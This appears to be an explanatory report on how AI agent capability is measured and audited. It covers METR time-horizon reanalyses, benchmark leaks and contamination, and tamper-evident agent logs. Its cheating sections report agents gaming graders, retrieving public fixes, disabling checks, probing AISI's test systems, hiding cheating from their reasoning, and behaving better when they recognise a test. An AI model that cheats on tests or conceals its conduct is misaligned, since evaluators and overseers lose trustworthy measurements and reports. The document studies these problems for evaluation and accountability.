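| Standard fit | 12 hours | about 1 h 10 min |
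| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Corrected for noise in task times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Every 50% figure falls within the original interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it. METR finds this somewhat reassuring but still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. However, the alternative estimates are all below the headline figure of 12 hours, so that figure looks like a high estimate rather than a central one.

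At least one correction raises time horizons instead of lowering them. METR bases a task's length only on successful human attempts, so an engineer who gives up after ten hours has no effect on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If the professionals METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical ones, by as much as individuals normally differ, horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

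Doubling times changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This is because if every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves, but the time from one doubling to the next stays the same.

Only errors that vary with task length can distort the trend. For example, if just the times for tasks above eight hours are inflated, recent models will seem to have advanced faster than they did. This is a real concern because the times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks are estimates. The opposite bias is also possible if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, whose quick work would make those tasks look too short and the trend too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

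However, the reanalysis varied only the human times, not the tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimate for any one model, but it still depends on which tasks METR includes.

### Whether a tenfold increase always means the same

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with item-response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together from the candidates' answers. They treated 26 models as the candidates and the 228 tasks as the questions, and estimated how hard each task was for AI. They then compared these difficulties with human time by fitting a spline, a curve whose slope can change to fit the data.

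Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model that can do a three-minute task can usually do most half-hour tasks too. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

The new curves predicted results on unseen task families better than a logistic curve with one shared slope on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. For most models, the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. It came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era, and the two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models. The flat stretch therefore changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

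Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart. METR may therefore have measured general software ability quite well, but assigned it hours that are somewhat off in the middle of the range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no guarantee that difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than a day. The November suite includes tasks that long, and if their difficulty levels off, progress would look faster than it was.

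Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, arguing that a benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because a small gain in score may mean a large gain in usefulness, or the reverse. If so, nobody can read the speed of AI progress off a chart of benchmark scores. Human working time was supposed to solve this problem, since an hour is a real unit. The spline analysis suggests that it does so only in part, though an uneven scale that somebody has measured is still much better than one that nobody can check.

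### Messier work than METR's tasks

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, even though the tasks behind it are unrealistic. METR agrees with much of this description of its tasks. They are self-contained, well specified and scored by a program, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the 2025 paper, and in follow-up work they did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

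METR defends the trend, and found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels. But even the trend doesn't hold everywhere, because the method requires that tasks that take humans longer also be harder for agents. When METR tested agents on video-understanding tasks, human time predicted success poorly, and Nguyen and Fithian cite similar findings by other researchers for a broad range of paid work. In such fields the fitted curve is nearly flat, so the point where it crosses 50% has little meaning.

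When instructions are very clear, time horizons can instead underestimate what agents can do. By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but Cotra notes that they were better than one would expect from a naive reading of the time horizons.

The November update partly addressed the criticism by adding tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

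The way models are trained is a likely explanation. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer immediately. It is harder to use when feedback is slow or unclear. For example, a researcher who picks a new direction may wait months to learn whether it was a good one, and training a model to make such choices would involve the same delay before each reward.

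## Leaked answers, shortcuts and test conditions that distort scores

In June, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, as it normally does, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

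Cheating is only one reason a score can mislead. An agent may give the right answer because it was in the training data (contamination) or because the agent found it during the run. The agent may also satisfy the grader without doing the task as intended (reward hacking). Test conditions such as the harness, token budget, time limit or computer's memory may help or hinder it. Some researchers count looked-up answers as reward hacking too. But contamination and looked-up answers need different remedies, since testers can block a website but can't easily remove an answer from a trained model.

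### Princeton's audit of its GAIA tests

For the final version of its reliability study, Princeton University audited the harness its agents had used to answer GAIA's questions and found three leaks.

Each task's file contained the question and, to make grading easier, the correct answer. The harness gave the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder where the file was stored. The researchers removed the answer from the file.

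Many tasks also had an attachment, and the harness gave the agent its file path. The path contained GAIA's name, so the agent could tell that it was taking a well-known benchmark and what to search for, although the name didn't reveal any answers. The researchers removed the name from the path.

In many runs the agent also went directly to a known online copy of the GAIA questions and answers. Many of the tasks require browsing, so the researchers blocked the common sites that host copies instead of disconnecting the agent from the internet.

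The blocklist is the weakest of these repairs, because the model can still find copies on other sites. Removing the name also won't stop a model that recognises the questions. An earlier test by Scale AI, which evaluates models, suggests how much online copies can affect scores. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%, according to *AI models can cheat on evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

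The Princeton audit also found faults that had lowered scores. The agent failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because the harness lacked a software component. The agent could read certain files but had no equivalent way to write them, and it couldn't load parts of many standard Python packages. A model's original GAIA score could therefore have been too high or too low, depending on how often it used the leaks and ran into the faults.

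### Fixes found during the run

Benchmarks made from real software repairs are especially vulnerable to leaked answers, because the developers' fix is usually public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding assistant. Cursor had a language model review 731 runs of SWE-bench Pro by Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without showing it which had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's version history, which was still in the test environment.

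Cursor then repeated the test in a sealed environment. The harness deleted the version history before each run, restored it for grading, and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

Opus 4.8's score dropped much less than one would expect from the 63%. If the model had been unable to solve any of the problems it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%. The drop was smaller because it could apparently have solved around three quarters of them unaided. The share of successes that involve cheating is therefore a poor guide to how much cheating inflates a score.

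A larger audit by Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, examined 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*). The researchers recorded a violation only if the evidence showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that the bypass was relevant to the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. The share was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The models did not all have the same access to the internet and version history, so some of these differences may come from the test setup.

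Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. A ranking by raw score would have put the newer model lower mainly because it cheated less.

Blocking the route an agent used to cheat isn't always enough. In one case study, a repaired task blocked a replay of the original cheat, but an agent could still reach the same protected information by another route. Luo and colleagues therefore also run new attempts on a repaired task and audit those that pass. No attempt got through their final repairs, though they tested only three cases this way.

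Developers who report scores on public benchmarks have to fix some leaks themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Poolside, describes leaks in all four agent benchmarks the company used. Poolside removed the leaked version history, offered its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers, and found no significant cheating in its own runs.

### Answers learned in training, and the case for private tasks

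A sealed test environment does not stop a model from reproducing answers that were in its training data. Testers can look for signs that the training data included a task, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, or compare the model's results on old and new tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, but the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The gap is consistent with contamination, but the new tasks may also be harder.

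Private tasks are much less likely to end up in training data. When METR tests an open model on its private tasks, the company running the model must not retain any data.

Keeping tasks private prevents outsiders from checking them. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro because it could read them, but outsiders can't tell whether the private ones are any better. Published transcripts also help with checking. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* notes that after users discovered that agents were finding fixes in SWE-bench's version histories, they could review old leaderboard runs to assess the effect.

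CAISI suggests publishing data on a representative subset and keeping the rest hidden, which seems the best compromise. METR's public tasks are not representative. According to METR, they include all of RE-Bench but only 28 of the 157 tasks in HCAST, the largest part of the suite. Excluding the public tasks removes a whole type of work along with the exposed answers, so the resulting drop in Opus 4.6's horizon is weak evidence of contamination.

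### How often agents cheat

An agent may pass a task without finding the answer by exploiting the way the task is graded. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past test runs and found agents that had disabled checks in coding tasks or written code to suit particular tests. On some security tasks, agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specific flaw they were supposed to.

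Agents may hack a test more often when they can see how it is scored. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, which lets agents see the scoring function, but only 0.7% on HCAST.

All five models that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on security tasks tried to cheat. The most serious case in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* involved a task that the institute had accidentally made impossible. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists each model's cheating rate.

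The company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 security tasks, and all but one of the models cheated under the ordinary instructions (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*).

| Source | Test | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench, security tasks | Successes due to cheating, as a share of all runs | 0.3% |
| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified | Same | 0.1% from finding newer code, 0.2% from gaming the grader |
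| Hamin and Edelman | CVE-Bench, security tasks | Same | 4.8% |
| The Decoder | AISI's security tasks | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Kouremetis | 23 security tasks | Successes that involved cheating | 37.1% |

These rates have different denominators. In Dreadnode's test, the average success rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the cheated runs, so agents succeeded by cheating in about 15% of all runs. That is still about 50 times CAISI's figure for Cybench. CAISI calls its figures lower bounds, and its audit predates the 2026 models.

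Telling agents not to cheat reduced the cheating rate in Dreadnode's test from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Agents also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. Four models cheated more under some of the instructions, but each model had only 23 runs per instruction, so one or two extra cases could explain the increase.

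Instructions can also forbid too much. CAISI had told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a security flaw, although its staff thought it reasonable to download the program's source code. Agents that followed the rule literally were at a disadvantage. The new instructions let agents use the source code but forbid them from consulting published analyses of the flaw.

### Flagging and re-scoring suspect runs

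METR looks for suspect runs using keyword searches, language models and manual checks by staff, and several people review each flagged run before its score changes. Spot checks would miss a lot, because in the 169 cheating runs collected for *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the median run had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheat. Researchers had planted the cheats in 128 of those runs, so natural cases may look different.

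CAISI started with reviewer models that flagged too much, then refined their instructions after people checked the results. The reviewers became more reliable once they could compare against the intended solution. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models, because a single model occasionally produces false positives and false negatives.

Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't work well. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit it, and less than half the time they described what they had done as wrong. Their visible reasoning was not much better evidence. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

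An agent's account of its work can also mislead human reviewers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating and at first thinking the grader was wrong, because Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations did not match those in the code.

### When a model recognises the test

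Agents can pick up clues from the environment that they are in a test. Jain gives the example of a task based on a bug from 2019. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of the program installed on the machine, which was newer and worked correctly. It inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and looked for the fix.

Agents can also behave better when they know they are being tested. In November, peralice put two models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model cheats less when told about a test, though few real tests include such an explicit statement. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls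 it tentative.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found substantially more references to being evaluated in GPT-6 Astra's visible reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can show.

The low cheating rates of the newest models are therefore hard to interpret. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of its test scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Astra's low rate may come from better training or from an ability to recognise such scenarios. METR warned in June that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection. If an agent stays honest because it recognises a benchmark, its score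 there is still valid, but nobody can infer from that score how honestly the agent works when it doesn't suspect a test.

### The same model under different conditions

An agent's score can depend on the computer it runs on, even without cheating. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings. Under the strictest, the system stopped any task that exceeded the recommended amount, even for a moment. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

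Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Removing the limit cut these failures by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. Agents could then use methods that need a lot of memory, which made the test easier.

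On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard packages and run out of memory under a tight limit, while others write the necessary mathematics themselves, so the memory limit can affect which model comes out ahead. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the test setups are documented and matched. It has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect. This is probably because models respond more slowly when demand is high, which matters most when a task has a time limit.

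Token budgets can affect scores more than hardware does. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, software scores rose by about 25% when agents could use 10 million tokens instead of 1 million. On AISI's security tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. Long tasks need the most tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget, and the past year's trend in security horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

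METR (2026) saw hardly any change when it quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. This is compatible with AISI's finding because METR started from 8 million tokens, close to the top of the range AISI tested on software. The right budget also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone assessing the most dangerous things a model could do needs the high-budget score, but a company that would never use 50 million tokens on a task doesn't.

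In the same experiments, METR compared its own harnesses with those Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their models, and found no significant difference. Harnesses seem to matter more for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench. METR also noticed that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and re-scored those runs.

| Model and test | Change | Effect |
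|---|---|---|
| A Claude model, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Anthropic) | Memory and processor limits removed | +6 points |
| SWE-bench, 227 problems (Anthropic) | Five times the memory | +1.54 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro (AISI) | 1 million to 10 million tokens | about +25% |
| Opus 4.5, METR's tasks (METR) | 8 million to 32 million tokens | Horizon almost unchanged |
| Opus 4.5, METR's tasks (METR) | ReAct replaced by Claude Code | No significant change in horizon |
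| GPT-5, METR's tasks (METR) | Triframe replaced by Codex | No significant change in horizon |
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro (Jain) | Version history and most of the internet removed | −14.1 points |

Sometimes a task won't run. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI. A model that solves 70% of those 477 tasks scores 70% if the testers ignore the missing 23, and about 67% if they count them as failures.

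## What an agent's log contains and how alteration is detected

Researchers could find the cheating runs in benchmark tests because the testers had kept full transcripts and had no reason to alter them. A company that runs an agent for its customers may have a reason to alter its logs. If a passenger disputes a refund, for example, the airline keeps the log and is also a party to the dispute. An outsider needs to know whether the log contains enough to reconstruct what the agent did and whether anyone has changed it.

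### The fields for one payment

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists eight things to record about every action an agent takes. The table below fills them in for the payment step of the refund example, with a few invented details. The last column shows what the same step would leave in a log that follows the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers details of the agent.

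| What to record | The refund payment | OpenTelemetry (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refund $412 to the card ending 7730 | In the model's output, which is optional |
| Rule checks | Policy version 12: full refund allowed, supervisor needed above $300 | No field listed |
| Human approval | Supervisor's identity, the request as shown, "approved", 14:02:31 | No field listed |
| Command executed | The call as sent, with amount, card and booking number | Tool name and call identifier; arguments optional |
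| Effect | Payment confirmed, booking closed | Type of error, if any; result optional |
| Information relied on | The policy text and booking entry, and the fact that this was a test database | Identifier of the data source; content optional |
| Software versions | Agent, refund tool and any add-ons | Agent version and model name, where available |
| Who delegated the task | The passenger, with no other agent involved | No field listed |

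The log needs to record both the proposed action and the executed command, even though they normally match. If the model asked for $412 and a faulty tool sent $4,120, the airline has to repair the tool, but a log that merged the two fields would not show that the tool caused the error. The log should take the effect from the payment system's response, because an agent can report a refund that never went through. It should also record any delegation between agents. If a booking agent had handed over the passenger's case, the entry would identify that agent, point to the matching entry in its log and state how much authority it had passed on.

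The approval entry has to identify exactly what the supervisor approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The mail system logs the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one for this email. The firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the file, so this email disproves the claim if the server's log is complete. The confirmation is not adequate evidence of approval, because the agent's own software wrote it and it shows only that something happened in the chat window under the user's account.

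In the refund example, an approval that named only the amount would also cover a $412 payment to a stranger's card. Even a precise approval can't show what the supervisor understood when giving it.

Under OpenTelemetry's defaults, the log would show that the agent called a refund tool, but not the $412 or the card. OpenTelemetry omits such details because they are often sensitive and take up a lot of space. The defaults suit engineers who want to know which tool keeps failing, but an auditor would need argument logging turned on and extra fields added for the approval and the rule checks. The conventions may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had not made an official release there by 21 August.

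Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, organises its logs around a test. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes four levels of data. The evaluation level records the task, model and scores, the sample level records the input, scores and errors for each attempt, and the two levels below record individual messages and events. Each event has a type, a time and its content. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* explains that events also sit inside labelled groups, and each group can include the identifier of its parent group, so a reader can see which steps belong together. This suits someone who wants to know why a run scored 0. An auditor of the refund would also want the policy version, which the test's author could add to the sample's metadata.

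Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, found no structured record of the agent's actions in ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework. Instead, 68 of the framework's 200 source files wrote their own log messages, bypassing the part of the program intended for structured reports.

### Whether to record the agent's reasoning

Yu wants the log to include the agent's reasoning, so that a reader can see why it acted as well as what it did. Supporters of this approach would record how the agent broke its goal into steps, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decision. If the refund agent had skipped the supervisor, its reasoning might show that it had misread the limit as $500.

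Bindschaedler and colleagues record only the action the model proposed, leaving out its reasoning. They argue that reasoning varies between providers and model versions, that it can expose private information or intellectual property, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it.

Reasoning is also weak evidence, since it often gives no sign that an agent has cheated. The approval and payment entries record whether the supervisor approved the refund, and the reasoning adds nothing to them. It could still help an engineer understand why the agent made a mistake. An airline could therefore keep the reasoning where its provider allows this, label it as the agent's own account, and not rely on it in a dispute.

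### How a hash chain exposes a change

An auditor also needs a way to detect changes to the log. The usual methods start with a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same record always gives the same hash, while changing $412 to $413 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 hash. The software must write every record in one fixed format before hashing it, because "412.0" and "412.00" have different hashes.

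In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes the amount in entry 5, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 6. Correcting that copy changes entry 6, so its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 7, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or swapping entries breaks the chain in the same way. The last entry has no successor, so the chain alone can't expose a change to it.

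Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 5 onwards, and the new chain will look valid. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that approves or refuses agents' tool calls, acknowledges this weakness in its own chain. Its verification program finds missing entries and mismatched hashes, but it can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the latest hash with a copy stored elsewhere.

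A secret key can keep outsiders from rewriting the chain undetected. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a chain in which every hash depends on such a key. The researchers altered ten-entry logs in five ways, 100 times each, and the check caught all 500 changes. In the most elaborate attack, they forged one entry's hash and adjusted the next entry to match, but they couldn't produce a valid hash without the key. The airline would hold the key to its own log, however, so this method wouldn't protect the passenger if the airline itself rewrote the log.

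### Proving that one event belongs to a batch

To check an early entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs every later entry up to a hash that the auditor trusts. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Suppose a batch holds eight events: the six steps of the refund and the first two steps of another passenger's case. The software hashes each event to get h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left, called the root:

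- h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

The payment is event 5. To prove that it belongs to the batch, the airline gives the auditor the record of that event and three hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. The auditor then follows four steps:

1. Hash the payment record to get h5.
2. Hash h5 with h6 to get h56.
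3. Hash h56 with h78 to get h5678.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the root.

If the airline has changed the amount, step 1 gives a different h5 and the final result doesn't match. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven events. Each doubling of the batch adds one hash to the proof, so a batch of about a million events needs only 20 hashes.

### Keeping a copy outside the operator's control

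The auditor's last step is useful only if the airline can't replace the root. If the airline keeps the only copy, it can change the payment, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. It could also show one version of the log to the auditor and another to the passenger's bank. Both versions would pass every internal check, and the only way to tell which is genuine would be to compare their roots with one that someone else had received earlier.

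The Flight Recorder, a prototype that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, publishes a value for each batch that also depends on the one before:

published value = H(root of this batch, previous published value)

Each published value links to the previous one, so if an entire batch disappears, the next value's link no longer matches. The prototype puts these values on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite it. The blockchain stores only the links and 32 bytes per batch, while the operator keeps the events.

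Bindschaedler and colleagues compare this with four other arrangements:

| What happens to the hash | Whom an auditor must trust | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|
| It stays with the operator | The operator | None |
| The operator signs it and sends it to others | The holder of the signing key | Negligible |
| It goes into a transparency log, a public list that allows only additions | The operator of that list | Low |
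| A timestamping service signs it with the time | The service | Low |
| It goes on a public blockchain | The blockchain network | Medium |

They recommend a blockchain only when the parties have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. For a company's internal audits, a hash chain in storage that prevents overwriting is enough, and two companies with an agreed auditor may find a timestamping service or transparency log cheaper and simpler. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also proposes a blockchain but acknowledges that these alternatives can offer similar protection under different trust assumptions. It warns that a log kept within the operator's own domain still requires trust in the operator, even if alterations would be detectable.

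For disputes about refunds, a timestamping service that neither the airline nor its passengers control would probably be enough. A blockchain also requires more prior agreement than its advocates suggest. The auditor has to know which account publishes the airline's hashes, and someone has to store the logged events and make them available. If the airline loses them, the auditor can use the published hash to prove that a log existed, but not to recover its contents.

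### How the Flight Recorder performed

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the prototype mainly on simulated agents that made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tool calls, including file changes, database queries, requests for approval and handovers to other agents. They started with a plain log and added one layer of protection at a time. To test the layers, they edited an event, deleted one, swapped two, or created a "fork", a second, internally consistent version of the log. They tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events.

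| Tampering | Plain log | With a hash chain | With a Merkle tree added | With a blockchain added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

As expected, the hash chain missed edits and deletions of the last event, and no configuration raised a false alarm. These results follow from how the methods work, so they mostly confirm that the software does what it should. They also make the configurations in the middle columns look safer than they are, because the simulated attacker who edited an event did not recalculate the later hashes. A dishonest operator would recalculate them, which amounts to a fork, and only the blockchain exposed forks.

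With all the layers in place, the software took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes to record an event. A plain log needed 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the extra fields and protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. An agent waits far longer than that for almost any tool. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch, and the software then had to prepare a blockchain transaction. In a replay of 38 events from five real coding runs, the delays followed the same pattern but were shorter.

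The cost of publishing depends mainly on the batch size and the network. The researchers measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network and converted it into dollars, assuming the fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency. The next table gives the cost for 100,000 events, at one event per second.

| Events per batch | Time between published hashes | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum | Cost on Ethereum itself |
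|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $688.50 |

Smaller batches add overhead but give an intruder less time to tamper with events before the system publishes them.

The researchers also planted failures in simulated logs and searched for the relevant events. In one case, a malicious instruction in a document had led the agent to take a harmful action. A plain text search for the rule check on that action returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, for a precision of 0.013. A search for who had delegated the action returned 13 events, also with only one relevant, for a precision of 0.077. When the log had separate fields for rule checks and delegation, both searches returned only the relevant event, for a precision of 1.0.

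This improvement came from the fields, and the hashes contributed nothing to these two searches. The comparison also favours the Flight Recorder, since the researchers planted the failures, wrote the searches, and used a plain log as the baseline instead of an established audit tool. Still, the result gives even companies that don't expect disputes a good reason to record approvals and rule checks separately.

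### Missing and false entries

Hashes protect only what the software has recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't aim for completeness, so an action that bypasses their recorder doesn't appear in the log. The recorder also can't guarantee that new entries are true once an intruder has taken over the agent's computer, because the intruder can write false entries and the software will hash them like any others. Hashes published before the break-in still protect the earlier entries.

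Zhao proves that no check of the agent's own log can establish that nothing is missing from it. Suppose the airline claims that its agent never paid a refund above $300 without approval. In one history, the agent paid two such refunds, both with approval. In another, it also paid a third without approval, and its software left that payment out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any check that reads only the log must return the same result for both. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, so a sound check has to return "undecidable". Signatures and published hashes don't change this, because they cover only the entries that the software wrote.

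In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness on real agent software. They added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding harness, and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or one other cause left gaps in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5. UK AISI lists a fix for a similar fault in Inspect, where agent commands could bypass the recording of the transcript.

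Careful reading is a poor way to find such problems. In another test by Dai and colleagues, the best of three language models flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. A second model flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of unaltered ones. Human readers, deciding by majority among three, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones.

Comparing the log with a record that the harness doesn't control worked much better. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program the agent started, and every file it changed. Their software then compared this outside record with the harness's log. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the outside record, and had invented or altered anything that appeared only in its own log. On 84 runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66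 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records.

A harness can defeat part of this check by giving false information to the model as well as the log. When Dai and colleagues made a harness report a failed software test to both as a success, the false result also entered the outside record of the conversation. But the outside record also included the test program's exit code, which revealed the false result in all 11 affected runs.

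The experiments covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever keeps the outside record is honest. The model's provider can help check that assumption because it has its own copy of each exchange. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the outside record exactly. Few companies that use agents are likely to have this protection already. Dai and colleagues had a language model review the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

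The airline is better placed than most because its card payment processor keeps its own list of refunds. An auditor who compared that list with the agent's log would find the third refund in Zhao's argument and could then look for a matching approval.

### Privacy and storage

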